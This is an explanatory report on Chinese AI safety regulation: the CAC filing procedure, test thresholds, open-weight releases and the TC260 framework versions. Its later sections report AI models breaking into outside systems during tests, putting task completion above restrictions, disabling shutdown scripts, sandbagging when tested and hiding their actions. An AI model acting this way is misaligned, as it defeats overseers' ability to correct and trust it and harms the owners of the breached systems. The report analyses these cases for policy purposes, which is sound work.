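# China's safety rules and practice for frontier AI, and their effects abroad

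## The institutions, companies and terms

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through the services offered to its public. Before offering a chatbot to people in China, a company must register it with the authorities and pass a security assessment, a procedure called filing in English-language writing. The company must also label what the chatbot generates. Since 2024, official guidance has also named two dangers that go well beyond what a chatbot says. Misuse is deliberate harm that a person does with a model's help, such as a cyberattack or weapons work. Loss of control is an AI system acting outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop or reverse. Both dangers chiefly concern frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at a given time.

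Several leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so what they do or don't test affects people outside China. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) argued in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that Western technology firms and national security analysts now need to understand how China handles AI safety, because it affects competition, the risk from Chinese military systems and dangers that could spread worldwide. Firms have to decide whether to build on a Chinese model, whose computers to run it on, and how to compete with companies that give their models away. Analysts have to judge what a model lets hostile people do, what the Chinese military gains, and which promises Beijing could keep. Both need to know who in China can compel developers to act.

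### Who does what

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most direct control over developers. It regulates online content and public AI services and runs the filing system. Accounts of its place in the hierarchy differ. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) puts it directly under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* puts it under the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and adds that the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Propaganda Department. The second account is more specific and probably explains the first. On either account, the CAC's main job is information control, and it also clears chatbots for release.

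Four ministries hold other parts of the subject:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards. One of its vice ministers counted nearly 200 key AI standards in August 2026, according to People's Daily's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, steers investment and computing infrastructure and has lately spoken for the government on AI legislation.
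- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and sets innovation policy.
- The Ministry of Commerce controls exports. In October 2026 it joined the science ministry in proposing to add AI models to China's list of export-controlled technologies, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) recounts.

The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, deals with espionage and threats to the state. It works mostly out of public view but sometimes addresses the public. In March 2026 it published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about OpenClaw, an AI agent (software that uses a model to carry out tasks on a computer by itself) that had spread quickly in China. The phrase passed a million views on one social network, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

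TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes AI safety standards under the CAC's direction. It also writes the Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guide to AI risks and countermeasures. In March 2026 it set up a working group solely on AI safety. The group's chair, Zhou Bowen, directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. One vice-chair comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under the industry ministry, and another from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

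CAICT also tests models. Its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its list of test topics, but the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of that list. In the past, CAICT has published results without naming the models, so the results are of little use to a firm choosing between products.

Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. Concordia is an independent group in Beijing that runs its own tests of Chinese and foreign models. It also writes the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the source of much of what outsiders read in English on the subject. The newsletter is detailed and fairly careful about what remains unproven, but Concordia writes documents and hosts meetings with some of the institutions it covers.

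No Chinese body both specialises in judging frontier models and has authority over all the ministries concerned. If that is right, testers in Shanghai who found a worrying result would have to persuade the CAC or a ministry to stop a release. Asia Society finds much the same gap between expertise and authority in Washington.

### A counterpart to the safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023. These are now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and both test advanced models. A small group of well-connected Chinese experts wanted a similar institute. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, describe a rather untidy contest in which Chinese panellists responded favourably to the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024, rival institutes appeared in Beijing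 and Shanghai, and people set up websites claiming to represent the national institute. In September 2024, Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a United Nations audience a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) emerged at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Its Chinese name puts development before safety and calls it a network, which is a better description because CnAISDA joins existing institutions: Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, and CAICT and CCID, two think tanks under the industry ministry. Its best-known figures are Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and China's only Turing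 Award winner; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Its postal address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a shorter article by the same authors, reported in 2025 that the network had no dedicated staff or budget of its own. A planning ministry official had confirmed that the government backed it, but the terms are unclear. Its main job is to represent China in talks abroad. The network itself does not test models, although several members do, and Asia Society still described it that way in 2026. Singer and colleagues interpret the design as a way for the government to avoid choosing one of the competing institutes over the others, which fits the history they give. British or American officials who ask for the Chinese equivalent of UK AISI will therefore meet serious people, but those people have no authority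 to order tests.

### Anquan

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". An official text about AI *anquan* may concern accidents, hacking, leaks of personal data, political stability or machines escaping control, and often several of these at once. Choosing one English word adds a distinction that the Chinese text doesn't make, so some translators use both. Ding, in *ChinAI #343*, translates the word in the title of a CAICT report as "Safety/Security".

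A Communist Party decision of July 2024 shows the difficulty. It set the goal of an AI *anquan* supervision system without specifying which risks it meant. The decision mentioned the goal alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, while the official explanation, as Singer and colleagues report, referred to jobs, privacy and international norms. Some foreign observers took the goal as a sign that China would found a safety institute.

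China Media Project makes the strongest case that Westerners hear what they hope to hear when China talks about AI safety. Its researcher Alex Colville examined a standard for generative AI services that lists 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as "undermining national unity and social stability". Ten of the 17 companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to the standard, so he infers that they understood the pledge in the same political sense. He also asked models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. All three praised government policy, and only Alibaba's named any programmes.

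This is good evidence that political content comes first in the tests a service must pass. It is weaker evidence about what the companies think of catastrophic risk, since a model that recites the official line on Xinjiang may or may not refuse to help with a nerve agent. CAICT's benchmark now includes deception and loss of control under the same word, *anquan*. The word also covers more ordinary problems. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led project concerned with data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models produce with confidence. A reader can therefore mistake a censorship rule for a safeguard against disaster, or dismiss a real safeguard as censorship. The only way to avoid both errors is to check which risks a document lists and what it obliges anyone to do about them.

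### The scale of legal force

Chinese documents on AI differ enormously in how far they bind a developer, and news reports tend to call all of them "rules".

| Kind of document | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Binds everyone it covers | The Cybersecurity Law, which legislators revised in October 2025 to add an article on AI |
| Departmental rule | Binds the services it covers | The CAC's rules on human-like AI services, in effect since 15 July 2026 |
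| Mandatory standard (code GB) | Binding technical requirement | GB 45438-2025, on how to label AI-generated content |
| Recommended standard (code GB/T) | Voluntary on paper | GB/T 45654-2025, on basic security for generative AI services |
| Guidance | None directly | TC260's Safety Governance Framework |
| Voluntary pledge | Reputation only | The commitments that 17 companies signed in December 2024 |

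China has no comprehensive AI law. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a law-firm review of 2025, describes the new article in the Cybersecurity Law as a general statement that supports AI development while stressing ethics, risk monitoring and assessment. The planning ministry promised in July 2026 to speed up a comprehensive law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November it again promised faster AI legislation and said developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, as SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* reported. Neither announcement immediately changed developers' legal obligations.

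Departmental rules are much more concrete. For example, the rules on human-like services forbid companies from offering minors virtual partners or family members, as AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains.

A document's formal rank can also be misleading. No statute compels a company to follow the recommended standard in the table, which is the one with the 31 risks that Colville examined. But the CAC judges filings by such standards, and a public chatbot cannot legally launch without filing, so for these services the standard is close to mandatory.

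The Safety Governance Framework is less binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the CAC, having issued its rules on generative AI, has preferred to maintain its influence by updating the Framework rather than rushing out more binding law. Version 2.0, from 2025, warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The warning shows official concern, but a developer who ignores it breaks no rule. On the whole, China's measures on political content are more binding than those on catastrophic risk.

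### The developers and their weights

A model's weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and they hold what the model has learned. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese writers usually say "open source" (开源), which promises more than most developers deliver, since they tend to keep the training data and code private. Once the weights are out, the developer cannot recall them, see who is using them or stop a user from training the safeguards away. (Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and access limits meant to keep a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully.)

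Six companies matter most here.

- DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model trained to reason through problems in steps. It releases its main models as open weights.
- Alibaba makes the Qwen family. It has published the weights of many Qwen models but has kept some of the largest, such as Qwen3-Max in 2025, on its own cloud.
- Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models and publishes their weights, including those of Kimi K3.
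- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models, also open-weight. It released GLM-5.3 in stages.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers its Doubao models mainly as hosted services and has published the weights of some smaller models.
- Tencent, the owner of WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models and has published the weights of a number of them.

A company's habits do not settle the matter for any particular model, and a buyer has to check the release and its licence.

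Companies give models away largely for commercial reasons. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* cites the attention, talent and investment that open models attract, and the business they may bring to Chinese cloud services. It also cites a shortage of chips, which makes it hard for a start-up to serve users and train its next model at the same time. Outsiders can examine an open model far more closely than a closed one. Beijing has so far allowed companies to release open models, though the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports signs that it may sort them into tiers by risk.

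### Four routes abroad

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A Chinese developer's safety decisions can create externalities in other countries through four routes, and each calls for a different response.

Chinese AI spreads abroad most widely through released weights. Research by MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that Chinese open models took 17.1 per cent of worldwide downloads over a year, against 15.8 per cent for American ones (cited in 凤凰网, *中国给AI装上“安全阀*, 2026). Those figures were already circulating in late 2025. They don't show how much the models are used, since a downloaded model may end up in a bank's customer-service system or never be used. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) therefore ask policymakers to find out how people deploy the models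 before acting.

Users of a hosted service send prompts to computers run by the developer or another company. The host can see the prompts, filter the answers, change the model overnight or cut the customer off. Using a non-Chinese host for a Chinese model removes the Chinese operator but doesn't change how the model was trained. Colville, for example, put his Uyghur question to DeepSeek's model through a third-party provider and still got the official line.

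AI systems can also cause harm abroad by acting in ways nobody intended. The clearest cases so far are American. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, and Anthropic later found that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems three times. Chinese models may share the underlying tendency. According to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek's version 4.1 and found large improvements over earlier models, but also cases where the model put finishing its task ahead of the restrictions on it. Fangcun benefits from demand for such tests and the newspaper is state-owned, so others would need to check the finding.

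The last route is through rivals' decisions, because a strong Chinese release can change what American companies and officials do even if nobody in America uses it. President Trump has refused to slow AI development, arguing that China would pull ahead, according to ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA* (2026). After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the hosts of the Trivium China podcast described worried policymakers in Washington and possible American restrictions on Chinese models. The pressure a release exerts depends partly on the capability lag, the time between a capability appearing in the leading model and appearing in Chinese ones. It also depends on how long people in Washington believe that lag is.

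## What a developer must do before releasing a model in China

China's AI rules mostly apply to public services, so a company that trains a model and keeps it in-house has few obligations to the CAC. But it needs the CAC's clearance before it offers the model to the public in China, for example as a chatbot.

Regulators wrote the rules one kind of product at a time, first for news feeds and shopping recommendations, then for deepfakes, chatbots and AI companions. A single chatbot can fall under most of these rules at once.

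| Rules | In force since | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation-algorithm rules | March 2022 | File algorithms that can influence opinion and assess their security; let users switch off personalised recommendations; no unfair price discrimination |
| Deep-synthesis rules | January 2023 | File the algorithm; label synthetic media; prompt users to get consent before they edit someone's face or voice |
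| Interim Measures for generative AI | August 2023 | Use lawful training data; assess security and file before launch; stop illegal output and correct the model |
| Labelling rules, with standard GB 45438-2025 | September 2025 | Put visible and hidden labels on generated content |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Existing network-security duties with higher fines; a general article on AI that adds no test |
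| Rules on human-like interaction services | July 2026 | Protect minors, intervene in emergencies and safeguard conversation data |

The older rules apply more broadly than their names suggest. According to Han Kun Law Offices' *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), the 2022 rules also cover search filtering and the algorithms that dispatch work, and the deep-synthesis rules bind the company that supplies the technology as well as the one that runs the app. A developer selling access to a voice model therefore can't leave the filing to its customers. Filing an algorithm under the 2022 rules takes fairly little work, and a company has ten working days after launch to do it. The Interim Measures led to a separate filing for generative services, which takes much more work and must be done before launch.

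### Which models the rules cover

Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Without filing, a bank can give its staff an in-house assistant, and an AI company can use its strongest model to write code or run experiments, however capable the model is.

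A service offered to the public needs a security assessment and filing if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". Regulators took the phrase from a 2018 rule about forums, chat groups, live streams and other channels through which people can address or organise a crowd. Officials interpret it broadly, so a company with a general-purpose chatbot should assume that it has to file, even though a chatbot talks to one person at a time.

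One recent rule does apply to research. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures requiring universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which review projects before they go ahead. AI Safety in China reports that certain high-risk projects also need a round of expert review. An institution may hire an outside centre for either review, but not the same centre for both. The draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that qualification. CAICT and another state institute still have to write the standards for assessing ethical risk, so it is too early to tell whether the committees will stop dangerous experiments or mostly produce paperwork.

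### Checking the training data

A company that wants to launch a chatbot has to start with the data used to train the model. The detailed requirements are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually called GB/T 45654-2025. The CAC judges filings by this recommended standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft it.

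The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of "core socialist values", among them subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful false information
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including their privacy, reputation and physical or mental health
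- two failures of accuracy and reliability, which matter in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

The first 29 define what the standard calls "illegal and unhealthy" information. Before the company collects data from a website, supplier or public dataset, it must sample the source, and it may not use it if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or unhealthy. It samples the data again after collection and then filters all of it. To check the result, assessors examine at least 4,000 items of each medium by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. They also check at least 10 per cent of the data with software, and at least 98 per cent of that sample must be acceptable.

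The company must also have records showing licences for open datasets, contracts for purchased data and consent for personal information. It must not scrape websites that forbid automated collection. If it uses foreign data, which here includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, it must combine that data "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio. A person must review every item that the company uses to teach the model safe answers.

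A companion standard covers training data in more detail. The American research centre CSET translated a draft as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and noted that "safety" in the draft included censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as well as preventing physical harm and disinformation.

### Testing the model's answers

The company now assesses its own model or hires someone to do it. It needs a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, updated monthly. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others. The company also needs two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer.

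| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each medium | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Generated answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Generated answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
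| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The 90 per cent pass mark for answers and the 5 per cent limit on bad content in a data source are in the body of the standard. The other pass marks and all the sample sizes are in an appendix headed "for reference". An official could accept a different method from the appendix's without breaking the standard, but a company that wants a smooth filing will probably meet all the numbers.

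The questions that a model should answer include ones about China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs. A developer can't pass by training the model to refuse everything political, because the model has to give acceptable answers to these questions. This probably helps explain why the models that Colville asked about Uyghur exchange programmes praised government policy instead of declining to answer.

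The 90 per cent mark also applies to the model's output before any external filtering, so a company can't rely entirely on a keyword filter and has to train the approved answers into the weights. If it later publishes those weights, users abroad get a model that keeps the political training but lacks the filters that ran on the company's servers.

### How much a pass proves

A model that gives 100 bad answers in the sample of 1,000 passes, because 90 per cent of its answers are acceptable. Each question targets one of the 31 risks, so this doesn't mean that a tenth of ordinary users would get a bad answer. The sample is large enough to check average behaviour, since a model that answered 12 per cent of such questions badly would pass only about three times in a hundred.

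The test is much worse at finding rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 answers, a chatbot giving ten million answers a day would produce the failure about a thousand times a day. A test of 1,000 answers would have only about a 9.5 per cent chance of including it (1 − 0.9999^1000), and one bad answer in 1,000 wouldn't fail the model anyway. Assessors would need roughly 30,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure.

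The pass mark also applies to all the risks combined. In a bank of 2,000 questions with 20 about trade secrets, a random draw of 1,000 would include about ten of them. The model could get all ten wrong and still pass. Political and discrimination risks get more questions and a separate refusal test, so a weakness there is harder to miss.

All of this is reasonable enough for a standard about ordinary content, but it becomes a problem when someone treats a pass as evidence about rare and very serious harm.

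### Filing, registration and labels

The company takes its results to the cyberspace office of the province or city where it is based. The application normally includes the self-assessment, the annotation rules, the keyword list, the test questions and the user agreement, and officials expect access to a working version of the service. If the local office is satisfied, it passes the application to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews it with other departments and may test the model again. Officials can send an application back for changes, and the company can't launch in the meantime, although the Chinese term for filing, *bei'an* (备案), suggests that a company only deposits a record.

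Beijing's city government claimed in February 2026 that it had cut the average wait for filing to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By then, the city had completed filings for 216 large models, more than anywhere else in China, and was giving companies one-to-one guidance. Testing requirements initially delayed some launches, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Mint cites.

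An app that simply calls a model already on the national list only needs to register with the local office. By 31 October 2026, there were 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Every app already on the market must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number. A Western firm with a Chinese supplier can look for that number in a minute or so, but it proves only that the service went through this procedure.

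The list is growing quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services at the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year. Another 497 followed in the first ten months of 2026. New filings rose from 48 in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, to 133 in September and October. These figures count services rather than separate frontier models, and one developer may file several.

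A developer must file a service even if its model runs on a phone instead of a server. etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) reported that the CAC listed services by Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun in September 2026. For such services, the standard requires checks on generated content, safety logs and updates whenever the phone is online.

The provider must also label the chatbot's output from the first day. GB 45438-2025, the mandatory labelling standard, distinguishes explicit labels from implicit ones. An explicit label is one a person can see or hear, such as a line of text on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. An implicit label is information inside the file that identifies the content as generated and names the service that made it. The labelling rules let a provider omit the explicit label if a user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling the content,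 but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. Labels help people and platforms recognise generated content, but anyone who runs downloaded weights on their own machine can leave the labels out.

The July 2026 rules add duties for companies that build AI companions rather than ordinary assistants. They cover services that provide "continuous emotional interaction" and exclude educational tutors and productivity assistants, as AI Safety in China explains. When a user appears suicidal, the provider must take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. An earlier draft would have required a human to take over the conversation, which would have been hard with millions of users. Children under 14 need parental consent, and the service must have separate modes for different age groups. Providers must also manage security from deployment to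 shutdown and may not give users' interaction data to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). The CAC's list for September and October included one companion service.

### After launch

A provider's duties continue after it receives its filing number. Under the Interim Measures, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model by further training or other means, and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records and report the matter. GB/T 45654-2025 adds continuous monitoring for attacks on the model, enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and suspension of users who repeatedly enter prohibited material.

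The company must also reassess the model after an "important" update. The standard doesn't define "important", which leaves a lot of discretion to a developer who changes a model every few weeks. In the introduction to its translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models.

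The CAC can order a company to correct or suspend a service, and the amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan in the worst cases. The regulator also runs campaigns. The first phase of one against abuses of AI applications dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. In February 2026 the digest had reported a crackdown on false information without AI labels.

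Those 14,000 products far outnumber the services on the official lists, which contained 988 filed services and 598 registered apps at the end of June, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Most of the products in the campaign were therefore probably small apps that had never filed or registered. The total is good evidence that the CAC polices the market, but not that it has penalised a leading developer over the safety of a frontier model.

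Courts are a second source of pressure on developers. The Supreme People's Court's *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (September 2026) gave judges their first general instructions on AI disputes. Unless a statute provides otherwise, a developer or provider is liable only if it was at fault, and judges are to consider what precautions it took and what was technically possible. A chatbot provider becomes liable for defamatory output if it fails to act after the victim notifies it. If a party refuses without good reason to produce important electronic evidence it holds, the court may assume that the evidence is unfavorable to that party.

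The court also told judges to consider how open and closed models differ, including how far their risks spread and who can control them. Someone who gives away a code module and openly describes its functions and security risks may get some relief from liability. This favours developers who document their releases, but it concerns lawsuits after harm and creates no duty to test beforehand. Similarly, under a draft by the National Data Administration, an AI company could reduce or escape liability if it has followed the law and taken reasonable precautions, according to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026).

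### What filing leaves untested

The 31 risks do not include helping someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. A question about producing a nerve agent could count under terrorism or danger to health, and a careful company could include such questions in its question bank. But the assessor only decides whether each answer is acceptable. The standard does not require anyone to measure uplift (how much more a person could do with the model than with a search engine and a textbook), or to attack the model persistently with disguised requests before release.

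Loss of control is even further from what the assessors check. They mark answers, but an agent's worrying behaviour is in its actions, such as using a password it should have left alone or hiding an error to finish a task. A model can give impeccable answers about history and still do these things. Official guidance discusses both dangers, and the authorities plan a mandatory standard for agents, but neither currently adds a test to the filing process.

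The exemption for internal use matters more as models improve. A developer may use a model for months before offering it to the public, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested and were not on sale. A similar accident could happen at a Chinese laboratory before the company was required to file anything. The ethics committees might review the project beforehand, and ordinary cybersecurity law would apply afterwards, but the CAC's content test would not be required.

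Publishing weights abroad also falls largely outside the procedure. The Interim Measures regulate services to the public in mainland China, and it isn't clear that uploading weights to an American website counts as one. A developer that also runs a Chinese chatbot will normally file that chatbot, so the regulator may well have examined a closely related model, but it won't have examined how the model behaves after someone else removes its safeguards through further training. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess open models and track their spread. They don't think such models urgently need regulation yet, but they want a permanent assessment centre in case capabilities increase suddenly, as AI Safety in China reports.

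### Foreign models

A foreign company that offers a chatbot to people in mainland China has the same duties as a Chinese one. If the foreign company doesn't comply, Article 20 of the Interim Measures requires the CAC to have the relevant bodies take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking the service. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China.

A Chinese app can't easily get around this by calling a foreign model. The lighter registration route is only for apps that call a filed model, and an app that calls an unfiled one would have no model number to display. However, GB/T 45654-2025 has no clause on where the underlying model comes from, so a Chinese company could in principle download a foreign open model, retrain it to pass the test and file the result as its own service.

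To release its own model in China, a Western developer would have to open its data records to Chinese officials and train the model to give acceptable answers about Chinese politics. For most firms, the realistic alternative is to work with a Chinese partner that has a filed model. The firm's product would then behave differently in China than elsewhere, so the firm should test the two versions separately.

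### The general AI law

China has been planning a general AI law for more than three years. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards a draft (DigiChina's *Forum*, 2023). The planning ministry's November 2026 promise gives some idea of the contents. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that officials want safety standards covering a model from development to use, transition periods for companies, and trial schemes in particular industries.

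Several groups of scholars have written unofficial drafts of a general AI law, and they disagree about how much it should contain. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has outlined changes to its model law that would require developers to monitor and assess the extreme risks of their foundation models, including catastrophes that start with a loss of control. The changes would extend these duties to agents. Scholars around the China University of Political Science and Law published a draft in 2024 and have since called for emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks, according to AI Safety in China.

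A Nanjing University group prefers a short "basic law". Its April 2026 draft is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the other two. It would ban some uses outright, such as terrorism and manipulating minors, and classify AI used in courts, health care and critical infrastructure as high-risk. Later regulations would supply the details. Other writers don't want a general law yet. In two state media articles that month, they argued that conditions weren't ripe and that a systematic statute would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

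For people outside China, the most important choice is whether the law's duties will apply to powerful models themselves or only to the services built on them. The Academy's proposal would apply duties to the models, so it could cover internal use and the release of weights. A short basic law might leave today's gaps open until regulators filled them. The planning ministry has spoken of a model's whole life, which suggests broader coverage, but it has published neither a bill nor a date, so a company planning a launch now should prepare for the existing filing procedure.

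## How official guidance treats misuse and loss of control

The filing tests don't cover loss of control or help with weapons, but Chinese officials have been writing about both since 2024. Their fullest account is the Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guide that TC260 updates every September. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of National Cybersecurity Week, according to a notice from the state news agency, 新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The CAC guided the work, and its data and technology centre helped draft it.

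The Framework lists risks, pairs them with technical countermeasures and gives advice for each stage of building and using AI. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, in a state television interview reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He also said that companies that follow it would earn more trust from customers.

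TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) is best read one risk at a time, from the description to the countermeasure and then to any standard or rule that adopts the countermeasure. For example, in September 2024 the Framework advised developers to label AI output clearly. Four months later, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry out the Framework, as Sheehan and Singer recount in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). The mandatory labelling standard took effect in September 2025.

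That is the most favourable example. The CAC had required labels on synthetic media since 2023, so it already wanted them, and they help it police content. Version 1.0 also advised developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. Two years later, the filing standard still has no separate check for such data.

Sheehan and Singer think TC260 writes mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. They point out that it launched version 2.0 at a domestic event, a week before China presented a different AI initiative at United Nations meetings. TC260 launched version 3.0 at the same domestic event. But within a day, the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, cited it when reporters asked about American researchers' warnings that AI could kill everyone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders'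 Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The Framework now serves Chinese diplomacy as well, which is a reason to give its general principles less weight than its technical detail.

### The three versions compared

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Inherent risks of the technology; risks in its application | Adds derivative risks to society and the environment | Keeps all three; gives agents and robots their own headings |
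| Weapons and cyberattacks | AI could help non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction and could automate hacking | Extremists could obtain weapons knowledge through a model that retrieves documents | Cyberattacks get their own heading, which includes attacks that agents start themselves |
| Open models | Flaws in a base model pass to the models built on it | Criminals could train malicious models more easily | Users can remove safeguards, and developers can't repair every copy |
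| Loss of control | A future AI might try to seize control | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first | Some models have already resisted shutdown and misled testers |
| Countermeasures | Keep weapons data out of training; trace how customers use a system | Adds circuit breakers and five levels of risk | Adds a framework for managing agents |

Guidance on loss of control has changed most. In version 1.0, TC260 listed it last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and upheaval in the social order. TC260 described a future AI that might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans. In 2025 the drafters added a sudden leap in intelligence to this description, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

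TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) still lists escape from human control among the derivative risks. It also adds an entry under ordinary model faults, listed near hallucination. According to this entry, a model pursuing a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get round security measures, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

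A box in the text gives examples. Some models, told by users to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Still others, trying to raise their test scores, broke out of their isolated environment and into real outside systems. TC260 attributes the examples to industry reports and names no company, but the last one fits the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026. Chinese officials evidently follow foreign findings closely, though the box contains no test results of their own.

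This change makes regulation easier because an assessor can tell a model to shut down and check whether it edits the shutdown script. It is hard to test whether AI will one day seek power.

In the preface to 3.0, TC260 also writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress as models learn and improve themselves, and that people may not be able to foresee or control where that leads. The statement of principles includes threats to human survival among the dangers that justify prompt action, whereas the corresponding passage in 1.0 named only national security, the public interest and people's rights. The statement also calls for research on shared norms for catastrophic risks, but this is a modest commitment, and the same sentence makes innovation in AI the first priority.

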